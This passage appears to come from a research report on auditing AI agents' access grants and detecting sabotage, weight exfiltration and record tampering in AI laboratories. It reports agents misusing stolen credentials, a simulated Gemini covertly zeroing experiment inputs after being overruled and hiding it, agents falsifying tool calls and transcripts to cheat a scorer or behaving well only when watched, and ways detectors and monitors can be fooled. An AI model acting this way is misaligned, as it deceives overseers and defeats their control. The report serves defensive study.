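Neither staff nor outsiders can read everything themselves. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

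The analysts could be less reliable at judging conduct than at arithmetic. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst that summarised the incident did not make clear that it was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to check the summary, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

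This supports the objection that a reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture, and wasn't confident that METR would have noticed.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the choice of model matters. Anthropic placed nine models at key points in the incident transcripts and asked whether the reasoning so far had been biased. Mythos 5 reported the bias in its own transcript only about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost always reported it. Opus 4.8, which does the first reading in Anthropic's offline monitoring, reported it only about 37% of the time on the research model's transcript. The models were answering as though the actions were their own, so they might do better as outside reviewers. Still,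 a model from the same company can evidently be a good judge, and the model that misbehaved may be a particularly poor judge.

A reviewing model's judgement also depends on what it reads. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that the internet was real when they saw it in small pieces, without the original model's interpretation. A laboratory could therefore have one model answer fixed questions about individual tool outputs and a different model read the whole transcript, with a person examining the cases where they disagree. Using another developer's model would make shared faults less likely, but the laboratory would have to let that model read some of its most sensitive records. The laboratory should also mix in transcripts whose correct verdict it already knows, to measure each reviewer's error rate.

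In the Probe-7 case, the researcher who set the task and the security colleague both approved the request, so neither should lead the review. The reviewer should interview them separately. Before showing the researcher what Probe-7 wrote, the reviewer should ask whether anyone wanted a copy of the checkpoint.

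## Can unusual patterns of access reveal sabotage or exfiltration?

Before a reviewer could investigate Probe-7's 140-gigabyte file, someone had to notice it among everything else that agents wrote that week. Programs can do much of this searching. How well they do it depends mainly on what traces a harmful act leaves and how rare such acts are.

### Harms with and without a trace

Weight exfiltration is one of the easier harms to detect because it usually requires a rare privilege and moves a lot of data. If Probe-7 sent checkpoint 40,000 outside the laboratory, the records would contain a grant, a 140-gigabyte read and an outgoing transfer of about the same size. Switching off an alarm leaves less evidence because it moves almost no data.

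An agent may not need extra privileges to corrupt an experiment, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an experiment's inputs with zeros in a simulation. The simulation, from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), made Gemini the main research agent on a fictional alignment project at Google DeepMind, where it had supposedly worked for two months.

The fictional team was training a model in a way that removed selected internal representations, and it had decided to remove those involved in introspection. Gemini read old messages in which it had objected that the model might lose the ability to say it withdrew its consent. The project lead had overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post. Gemini reasoned that the team would restart a cancelled run, so it secretly put the zeros in place and left them out of its summary to the team.

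The evidence was outside the broker's records. A storage log would have recorded Gemini's write to the run's folder before the run began. The team's own diagnostic measurements barely changed. The training program never compared the file it loaded with the approved one, which would have exposed the change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although each sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. These figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real laboratory, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that produced the behaviour and refined it partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion may not have made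 much difference, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

The only other covert case was a single run in which Kimi K2.6 made a backup copy of a checkpoint. A laboratory that required a grant to copy checkpoints could have caught Kimi from access records, but not Gemini.

### Reconciliation

Reconciliation is the simplest detector and should come first. It matches each credential to an approved request and each use to a credential, so it doesn't require a definition of normal behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia prefer checks that need no model wherever possible, partly because they add only microseconds of delay. Comparing two identifiers with a program also avoids the risk that instructions hidden in an agent's text can mislead a model that reads it.

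A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as someone using the break-glass path, a service sending its logs late, or two clocks differing by a minute. The laboratory can fix most of these causes, so false alarms should become less common over time. The bigger weakness is that reconciliation treats every approved grant as valid, even one that lists no permitted destinations.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes behaviour the laboratory already knows it doesn't want. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses two kinds. A single-event rule looks at one action, such as a shell command that contains a particular pattern. A sequence rule looks for a combination of actions, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. Sequence rules suit exfiltration because reading a checkpoint and sending a file are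 both ordinary on their own.

Rules work well when what they look for has a fixed form. Uber uses pattern matching to stop employees' coding agents from sending passwords and access keys to outside models. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports that this check correctly identified 206 secrets and made 6 mistakes. It also reports that simple checks fail when the harm depends on what a tool does or what the company's policies allow.

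Detection rules tend to weaken over time because staff add exceptions when a rule produces too many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. For example, a laboratory might exempt nightly backups from its rule about large transfers and then forget about the exemption for two years. An expiry date on each exception would help, as it does on each grant.

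### Comparing agents on the same task

Many harmful requests break no rule and stand out only because they are unusual for the agent that makes them. Since 2018, Google has used a detector called Facade to look for unusual access by its employees (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). One neural network summarises what the company knows about a person's role and colleagues, and another summarises who has previously used a document or database. Facade scores each access by how badly the two summaries match. Google trains the networks on real accesses mixed with artificial ones that pair one person's role with another person's access, so it needs no examples of real attacks.

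In theory, this training ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action and context) ÷ (P(action) × P(context))

The lift of an action in a given context is its probability in that context divided by its overall probability. Suppose 2% of all grants in a laboratory are for reading checkpoints, but the figure is 40% among grants for interpretability tasks. Probe-7's request to read checkpoints for an interpretability task then has a lift of 20, which is ordinary. If only 0.01% of grants for documentation tasks are for reading checkpoints, the same request from an agent that writes documentation has a lift of 0.005, and someone should look at it. The overall rarity of a privilege is therefore not a reason for suspicion when the privilege is common for that kind of work.

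Facade doesn't cover AI agents, because it relies on meetings, code reviews and management structures. An agent has none of these, and Kantchelian and colleagues consider it an open question what should replace them. The task, the delegator and the model version seem like good candidates.

One of Facade's filters could be dangerous if a laboratory copied it unchanged. It discards an alarm if several people with similar colleagues used similar resources at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. This assumes that an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several people than one. But a hundred copies of one model may all misbehave for the same reason, and the filter would then discard the alarms because so many agents were misbehaving together. It might well have discarded alarms about many of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

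*Hodoscope* (2026) describes an approach that suits fleets of copies better. It compares groups of agents, such as those running on different models, and looks for actions that are much more common in one group than in another. If every copy of Probe-7 reads twice as many checkpoints as agents on an older model doing the same work, this comparison can show the difference even though no copy stands out from the others. A person still has to decide whether the difference is misbehaviour or a new way of working.

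### Models of sequences

A sequence model learns the order in which agents normally do things. In *TraceAegis* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues use one on a simulated hospital agent that reads a patient's symptoms, analyses them and suggests a department. The program identifies which tools usually follow which in normal runs and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

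A new run must pass a check on order and a check on content. An agent fails the first if it suggests a department before reading the symptoms. It fails the second if it sends someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist, even if it used the tools in the right order.

For Probe-7, the normal order would be to request the checkpoint, load it, run the prompts, save the activations and train the probe. Loading the checkpoint and then writing a file of the same size would depart from that order. But a research agent often has to try something new, so its actions are harder to predict than those of a hospital agent, which does much the same thing for every patient. I expect this kind of detector to work best for routine jobs inside a laboratory, such as evaluations and backups, and to raise many false alarms about exploratory research.

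### Counting requests across a fleet

Some problems are visible only in totals. Suppose that agents across a laboratory request permission to change monitoring settings 4 times a day on average, and one day they request it 15 times. The usual starting point for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly k requests in a day is

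P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

The probabilities for 15 or more add up to about 0.00002, or 2 days in 100,000. The laboratory would wait about 137 years, on average, for such a day to happen by chance. But a laboratory that tracked 500 counts like this one would get a false alarm about every 100 days.

The larger problem is that agents rarely make requests independently. Suppose researchers launch agents in batches of five identical copies, and either all five make the request or none does. An average of 4 requests a day then means 0.8 batches a day, and 15 requests means three batches. The Poisson probability of three or more batches in a day is 4.7%, so a count that would be almost impossible if requests were independent occurs about one day in 21, even though no agent is misbehaving.

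A laboratory can avoid this mistake by setting its threshold from the spread of past counts. Batches of five give the daily count a variance of 20, while the simple Poisson model assumes a variance of 4. The laboratory could also count each batch once, but it should keep the original count too, because otherwise a batch of 5 and a batch of 700 would look the same. An unusually high count is not by itself evidence of what the agents want, since a broken task can send a whole batch looking for access it shouldn't need.

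Counting requests also misses harmful ones when there are only a few. If Probe-7 makes one harmful request on a day with four ordinary ones, the total of five is unremarkable.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a broker issues 200,000 grants in a year, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful grants and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 18 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real.

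The detector still finds 18 harmful grants, compared with an expected 0.2 in a random sample of the same size. It raises about 39 alarms a week, which is manageable given that about 50 agent runs reach Anthropic's human reviewers each week. But reviewers may read alarms less carefully after finding nothing wrong in a hundred in a row.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same point about ordinary computer security. It considered a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged about 1 record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false.

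A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful grants, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the laboratory investigates only grants that both checks flag, it investigates about 14 harmful grants and 20 harmless ones, so about 42% of the alarms are real.

Before any check, the odds that a grant is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the first check multiplies those odds by 90, which is the check's 90% detection rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate. An alarm from the second check multiplies them by 80. If both checks raise an alarm, the odds are 7,200 to 9,999, a probability of about 42%.

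The second multiplication is valid only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Suppose both are language models that read Probe-7's stated reasons and tend to flag vague ones. Most of the 2,000 harmless grants that the first model flagged have vague reasons, so the second model flags 1,600 of them too, instead of 20. The table assumes that the 16 harmful grants the second model flags are all among the 18 that the first model flagged.

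| Checks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 18 | About 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | About 14 | 20 | 42% |
| Two checks that read the same stated reason | 16 | 1,600 | 1% |

The second check now adds almost nothing. Sharing the text also weakens detection, because a persuasive reason can get a harmful request past both models.

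In a better pair, one check would compare the request with other agents' requests on similar tasks, and the other would compare the outgoing data with the permitted destination. Probe-7 writes neither record. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a similar system that escalates a confirmed alert only if it has at least two distinct types of evidence. A laboratory should still test whether two checks are independent. It can take a few hundred harmless grants that the first check flagged and measure what share the second also flags. If that share is far above 1%, the calculation for independent checks doesn't apply.

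### What detectors found among employees

Companies were looking for employees who misuse their access long before they worried about AI agents. Many researchers test their detectors on the CERT datasets, which contain artificial records of emails, file accesses, web visits, logins and device connections. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports that Audit-LLM, a detector built from several language-model agents, had an accuracy of 96.1% on one version of the CERT data and 95.9% on another.

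Accuracy is a misleading measure for rare events. In the example with 200,000 grants, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

The CERT datasets also simulate normal behaviour by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much less predictable, so detectors will raise more false alarms in a real company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the different artificial records are not guaranteed to agree with one another. According to *Chimera* (2025), such datasets commonly leave out network traffic and system calls, which are among the records a laboratory would most want when looking for stolen weights.

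Google's test of Facade was much more realistic. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, including plans for unreleased hardware and AI research. They used the access they already had, and Google mixed their activity with that of everyone else in a company of more than 100,000 people. If analysts investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would find 3 or 4 of the 15.

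That is impressive for so few investigations, but most of the attackers would have escaped. The result also assumes that an analyst recognises every attacker they investigate. The volunteers had instructions to look outside their own area, which is what Facade is good at detecting. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade is unsuitable for catching an employee who steals files relevant to their own job. For an agent, the equivalent would be Gemini's sabotage of its own project.

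*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports better figures for a Microsoft detector built on language models. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. This doesn't contradict the base-rate calculation, because the detector appears to look for missing steps in security incidents, where real attacks are far more common than in everyday activity. The figure also doesn't include attacks that the detector missed, and only some customers graded their alerts.

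### Tests on agents

Uber's system is one of the few detectors for AI agents with published results from everyday use. It covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A fast model screens every session, and a slower one examines suspicious sessions using company policies, known attack methods and the source code of the agent's tools. Human analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless (mostly activity by the company's own security testers), and 49% to be false.

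The same system raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 260 harmless tasks. Li and colleagues explain that many false alarms in the company came from long, complicated sessions, such as those that analysed large codebases, and that the benchmark doesn't reproduce how often different incidents happen in practice. The benchmark is also small. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 1.15% would have a 5% chance of raising none in 260 tasks, and at 10,000 sessions a day it would raise about 115 false alarms daily.

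The system caught 28 of the benchmark's 42 attacks. It did worst on abuse of permissions, where it caught 1 of 5. Five attacks are too few to prove much, but this category is the closest to misuse of grants. In the company, the real problems were most often exposed credentials, so the 34% doesn't measure how well the system detects misaligned agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rules that need little computation could decide which actions a language model should examine. They used recorded runs in which agents did office work, sometimes under pressure from simulated colleagues to do something unsafe. When the model examined every action, it caught 81.5% of the 81 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the 68 safe ones. When the rules chose which actions it examined, it caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, while processing less than a third as much text.

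These figures may overstate how well the method works. In a separate set of runs used to check the method during development, the version with rules wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs. The auditing model's safety filters also sometimes refused to process records that contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Without the 14 unsafe runs flagged only because of a refusal, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The test also left out runs in which the harm was unclear or incomplete, which probably made it easier.

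Liu and colleagues had higher scores on their artificial hospital data. The best version of their detector caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs and, judging by the published scores, wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones. In a test by a technology company's own attack team, the detector caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that test.

The next table applies the rates from these three benchmarks to the broker with 200,000 grants and 20 harmful ones.

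| Test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | True alarms at the broker | False alarms at the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, hospital agent | 289 of 300 | About 10 of 300 | 19 | About 6,700 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with rules | 59 of 81 | 4 of 68 | 15 | About 11,800 |
| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 | 13 | Between 0 and about 2,300 |

This conversion is crude. A grant is much smaller than a whole run, and most grants are more routine than a benchmark task, so real false-alarm rates might be much lower. But a test with 68 or 300 harmless cases is too small to show that a detector is good enough for 200,000 grants. To establish a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need to run the detector on roughly 30,000 harmless grants without a false alarm. It could collect these from its own broker within a few months, though it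 would have to be fairly confident that they were harmless.

Harmful examples are harder to find. A laboratory can plant some by having agents make requests that reviewers would want to catch, as Google did with its volunteers. The planted cases should include work within an agent's own project, or the measured detection rate will be too high. OpenAI's July 19 alert about unusual identity-related calls found real misbehaviour, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

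A detector also doesn't identify the cause of the unusual access it flags. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats detecting abnormal behaviour and diagnosing its cause as separate tasks, and a reviewer still has to do the diagnosis.

### When the model changes

Switching an agent to a new model can immediately change how it works. It might request checkpoints earlier, run more jobs at once or divide its work among more subagents. A detector trained on the old model's behavior could flag all of these changes.

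Even minor changes to an agent can make a detector of unusual behaviour slightly less accurate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test on agents doing airline tasks that changed only how randomly the model chose its words. Before the change, the detector ranked a random failed run as more unusual than a random successful one 81.8% of the time. This fell to 79.3% after the change, and refitting the detector to the new behaviour brought it back to 81.4%. Replacing the whole model would probably have a larger effect.

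Routine updates can also trigger alarms in ordinary software. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), engineers installed a routine update on a parking service, and all three methods for detecting a change in behaviour raised an alarm. The combined alarm came about ten minutes later. The system then recommends retraining the detector, which makes sense for a parking service.

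For AI agents, automatic retraining could lead the detector to treat misbehaviour as normal. If a new model copies checkpoints to shared folders from its first day, its first week of records will contain many examples of this. Google tested a similar risk by adding its simulated attacks to Facade's training data as if they were normal work. With up to four copies of the attacks, Facade could still find some of the activity when analysts checked 1 event in 100,000, but with 256 or more copies it did worse than chance. A fleet of identical agents could repeat an attack 256 times in an afternoon, far more easily than an employee could.

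It is safer to measure the new model before it gets real privileges. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes running an agent repeatedly on the same task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. A laboratory could do this for the old and new models on a few hundred past tasks, then compare the privileges each requests. If the old model asked for weights in 12 tasks and the new one asks for them in 60, someone should read the extra requests before the detector learns to treat them as normal. The laboratory should also run the old baseline alongside the new one for a while, which is another use for the model version in each grant record.

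This comparison can miss a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Reviewers should therefore randomly check more records than usual from the model's first weeks of real work, when no detector has a trustworthy baseline yet.

### Slow and spread-out requests

A detector that checks only one request or one day at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorized steps can add up to something nobody approved. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

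Detectors that constantly update their baseline are especially weak at catching slow changes. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates an agent whose use of tools changed slowly. The warning score from a detector with a rolling baseline rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within about 40 steps, because the baseline had adapted to the change. A fixed reference, such as the permissions the agent started with, avoids this. The simulation also included agents that delegated work through longer and longer chains. A detector that only counted tools couldn't detect this at all, so a laboratory needs delegation records as well as tool counts.

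Small changes are easier to detect over longer periods. Suppose the average number of requests to change monitoring settings rises from 4 a day to 5. No single day looks unusual, but over 100 days the laboratory gets 500 requests instead of the expected 400. Under the simple Poisson model, the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) is 20, so the excess is five standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. If the requests come in batches of five, the standard deviation is about 45 and the excess is only a little over two standard deviations, which is worth investigating but not conclusive.

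The laboratory should keep the total per checkpoint, because a per-agent total restarts from zero with every new run and never adds up work that several copies share. Total reads would be useless, since many agents legitimately load checkpoint 40,000 onto the cluster and each load moves 140 gigabytes. A running total of checkpoint-derived data sent anywhere else would be more informative, and the broker could require a new approval once it passed, say, 30 gigabytes. Probe-7's largest plausible activation file was 25 gigabytes, so a few honest projects would soon reach the limit. The approvers would then have to read each project's purpose and decide whether to raise the limit.

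## What happens when the agent can shape the record?

Reviewers and detectors depend on records that an agent can partly control. Probe-7 writes the stated reason for its requests, chooses how many to make, and works on a machine whose output goes into its transcript. It can therefore create a misleading record without breaking into the access broker. Accidents, such as a machine crash, can also make records unreliable.

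### Seven ways a record can fail

The table shows which parts of a grant record an agent can influence in each case, and which parts only the broker controls. Every row except the one on later changes assumes that nobody has broken into the broker or its storage.

| Failure | What the agent can influence | What only the broker controls |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in a request | Stated reason; also the task and delegator, if the broker copies them from the request | Time, decision, policy version, credential identifier |
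| False picture of what the agent did | Links to uses, if they rely on the transcript or on logs from the agent's machine | Permitted resource, start and expiry |
| Later change or deletion | Every field, if the agent can write to the stored trail | Nothing, after such a break-in |
| Action outside the broker | Whether an entry exists at all | The list of credentials it issued |
| Loss in a crash or reset | Links to uses stored on the agent's machine | The rest of the entry, which it stores elsewhere |
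| Too many records to read | Number of requests, length of stated reasons | Limits on both |
| Good behaviour for the record | Which privileges it requests, and when | Nothing that helps, because every field is accurate |

An agent can give a false reason for an access request simply by writing one. Faking its identity is harder if the broker checks a token, but an agent with a stolen token could still do it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent chose a stolen account that looked well established to request access to a dataset, because it thought the dataset's owner would be more likely to approve. The owner's record would then name the wrong requester. On the agents' message board, each agent typed its own name as text, and METR found one agent reporting that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action.

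When an agent acts outside the broker, there is no grant record to falsify, so only reconciliation can reveal what it did. Examples include the forged tokens and the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI reported.

Important entries can be hard to find in a very large record, even when every entry is true. The message board held about 1.2 million entries. Within a day of its creation, the list of top-level entries alone had reached 14 megabytes, and agents began setting up separate mailboxes because they had trouble reading it. This seems to have been a by-product of heavy use, but an agent could flood a record on purpose. If Probe-7 made 500 trivial requests in an afternoon, an approver could easily miss a request for the monitoring settings.

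The hardest failure to see is an agent behaving well only because it expects its record to be read, as happened in the OpenAI incident. The agents could already calculate the flag, the secret string that proves success on a task, but they expected a scorer to search their transcripts for its first appearance and reject any agent that had found it the wrong way. Many therefore avoided looking at the flag for their own task, and some warned newcomers not to look. Their transcripts accurately showed that they hadn't looked, but they had held back only so that they could cheat later. Probe-7 might similarly avoid asking for weights in its first month because it expects someone to read those requests.

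### Falsified transcripts

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from the incident for signs of tampering. At least 20% of the agents, or about 260, showed clear interest in tampering. This is probably an underestimate, because the model that searched the transcripts seems to have interpreted the question narrowly. Some earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

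At least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, contained falsified tool calls, meaning the transcript doesn't match what the machine did. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. At least a dozen agents helped develop the falsification methods. By the end of July 9, the day after the board began, at least 30 agents had falsified something.

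All the cases METR found were small tests like this one, and easy to spot. The agents also had to prepare each falsification with actions that appeared in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell roughly where the record stopped being reliable. After that point, though, an agent could hide what it was doing.

Agents had much less success changing past entries. They could edit or delete logs on their own virtual computers, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from elsewhere. The agents usually understood this, but some tried anyway in case it helped. METR saw no successful change to earlier transcript entries between July 7 and July 13.

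Some agents also hoped to trigger a reset of their virtual computer, which would have wiped recent activity from the transcript. METR found no sign that this worked, but a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence of its own success. METR is still fairly confident that no attempt succeeded, because agents discussed their many failures on the message board, and a reset did not delete messages there.

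A second record is useful even after an ordinary reset. When METR traced 100 random messages to their authors, two came from an agent whose recent activity a reset had erased. The agent had found messages under its own name and did not remember sending them. A broker's entries would survive a reset, as those messages did.

The tampering was mainly aimed at the automated scorer. In every case METR saw, the reasons agents gave for manipulating transcripts were about the scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

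This is only partly reassuring. Agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks at both companies, and laboratories often use automated checks to decide whether to grant a privilege. A false transcript can also mislead a person even if the agent wrote it for a machine.

A crash at 14:35 could innocently explain Probe-7's 140-gigabyte file. But if the only evidence of the crash is an error message in the transcript, Probe-7 could have invented that message by falsifying a tool call. Rerunning the model from that point would not help, because the rerun would include the same message. The reviewer should check whether the cluster's scheduler recorded a crash.

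### Do METR and OpenAI contradict each other?

OpenAI's technical report sounds more reassuring than METR's. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two accounts agree about past entries, since METR saw no successful changes to those, but they seem to disagree about falsified tool calls. METR says agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts OpenAI gave it. It also guesses that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents found their flags, that model would have read transcripts like these. If so, the model would have seen the false outputs.

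OpenAI may be using "affected" to mean only that somebody edited or deleted a log entry. Its statement would then be true of a log that preserves exactly what the agent's machine returned, even if that output is wrong about what the machine did.

The statement may also cover different runs. It appears in a discussion of how models cheated, much of which is about training, whereas METR studied evaluations from one week in July. However, OpenAI says the models were trying to hide that they had got the flag by cheating, which sounds very much like the behaviour METR describes.

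There was also hardly anyone for the falsified calls to mislead at the time, because the scorer did not check how agents had found their flags and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' chain of thought. If no grader or monitor was reading the transcripts, even convincing falsified calls could not have fooled one.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a critical post on LessWrong, goes too far in saying that OpenAI's statement "has been proved false", because OpenAI hasn't specified which logs it meant. Most likely, OpenAI was describing whether agents had changed the stored logs, and METR was describing whether the logs were true. But OpenAI received METR's draft with the new findings a week before the two reports came out, so it could have mentioned the falsified calls and explained whether its monitors would have seen the false outputs.

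Grant records could have the same ambiguity. A laboratory might correctly announce that nobody has altered its audit trail, even if agents wrote hundreds of false reasons in it.

### Four incidents without concealment

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents where its models broke into outside systems. This suggests that misaligned agents don't always tamper with records, even when they do serious harm.

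But the four incidents involved only seven runs. If Claude falsified tool calls at the same 7% rate as the agents in METR's dataset, seven runs would still more likely than not show no cases. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide, because four of them were the same model attempting the same test. Anthropic has also not yet investigated the fourth incident as deeply as the others.

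The circumstances were different too. Each Claude model worked alone, while OpenAI's agents could use the message board to copy a method that others had spent days developing. OpenAI's agents also thought they would fail if a scorer saw how they had found the flag, which gave them a strong reason to tamper. The comparison therefore can't show that one company's models are more honest than the other's.

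An unaltered transcript can also be unreliable. Mythos 5 left its record intact, but its repeated claims to be in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Why a clean record can be weak evidence

The falsified calls in METR's dataset may have been obvious partly because more skilful falsifications are harder to find and so less likely to be counted. The 96 transcripts are therefore a sample of detectable tampering, which may differ a good deal from tampering as a whole.

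An agent's ability to shape the record affects how much a reviewer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose that 1 in 100 agents does something seriously wrong and tries to hide it, and that honest agents always leave clean records. If the dishonest agents are clumsy and 90% of them leave visible traces, a clean record reduces the probability that an agent is dishonest from 1% to about 0.1%. If they are skilful and only 10% leave traces, the probability falls only to about 0.9%, and the reviewer cannot tell from a clean record which case applies.

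A more capable agent can write a more convincing reason and a more plausible transcript, so evidence from these fields probably weakens gradually as models improve. The recorded time of the broker's decision, by contrast, stays reliable until an agent can break into the broker or its storage, and then it may become worthless all at once. OpenAI's agents could already break into the package server in June.

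The 20% figure has a related weakness, because it relies on agents revealing their interest in tampering. OpenAI says its models were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their chain of thought. METR looked for evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, apparently because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in evaluations like these, so future agents may expect someone to read it. If the figure then fell from 20% to 5%, it would be hard to tell whether fewer agents wanted to tamper or fewer wrote about it.

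### Would serious tampering have left traces?

METR acknowledges that sufficiently ambitious and successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript. But it argues that the small tests it found are far from tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If agents had attempted such tampering, METR would expect to see some intermediate cases, such as an agent that falsified many calls but left a few mistakes.

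The agents probably did not also perfect an invisible method that week, because they worked openly and made many mistakes. METR could see in the transcripts that their methods improved in several stages between July 9 and July 11, and the agents shared their results on the message board. Their failures were visible too. One agent warned others to stop an experiment after several volunteers went silent, and METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

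The message board provides a further check, because a hidden command that posted a message would leave a message with no matching action in any transcript. Of the 100 messages that METR traced, only two had neither a matching action nor a known reason for lacking one, such as a reset or a transcript that ended early. The search may have missed the actions behind those two. The tracing makes widespread hidden messaging unlikely, but it can't detect hidden commands that posted nothing, and *The agents used better integrity primitives* is right that nobody can prove every command in the transcripts was the one that ran.

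METR's argument depends on how good its search was at finding the cases in between. If there were five such cases and the search had a 50% chance of noticing each one, it would miss all of them only 3% of the time. If there were 300 and it had a 1% chance of noticing each, it would miss all of them about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the search would miss each case independently, but agents using the same method might all go undetected.

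METR did not measure this rate, and there are reasons to think it was well below 100%. Its first search for deception missed the falsified calls entirely. The later search that found the 96 transcripts missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the message board. METR also says it didn't thoroughly check the board for messages about more ambitious tampering. It could have got a better idea of what the search could miss by planting falsified calls, some harder to detect than others, in a set of transcripts and counting how many the search found.

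METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. The missing activity might also contain more tampering than the recorded activity. Tampering experiments sometimes seem to have crashed the agents' machines, and METR found weak circumstantial evidence that these experiments caused some of the resets. If so, the experiments would have erased some of the records of the tampering.

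Lack of time may be another reason METR saw only tests. The most powerful methods appeared on the morning of July 11, and a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 the next day, probably because some outside process shut them down. Many had not yet submitted an answer, so they may never have had the chance to use a falsified transcript for its intended purpose. METR's reply is fairly convincing evidence that serious tampering had not happened by then, but much weaker evidence that these agents would have refrained from it.

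It would also be less convincing for agents that start with a finished method. The agents that forged an administrator token on July 19 used key material and code that earlier agents had left behind. If agents inherited a method for falsifying transcripts in the same way, the early experiments would be in the earlier agents' records, and a reviewer who looked only at the new agents might find no intermediate cases.

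## How can the record be protected, and what does protection leave open?

Agents in the OpenAI incident apparently changed no saved transcript entries, because OpenAI kept its copies out of their reach.

### Keeping the writer away from the agent

Grant records can have the same protection. The access broker writes each entry and immediately sends it to storage that the agent can't change. The administrators of the agent's environment shouldn't be able to change it either, because agents may become administrators, as OpenAI's did in June. The storage therefore needs its own accounts and administrators, and the broker's credential should allow the broker to add entries but not overwrite or delete them.

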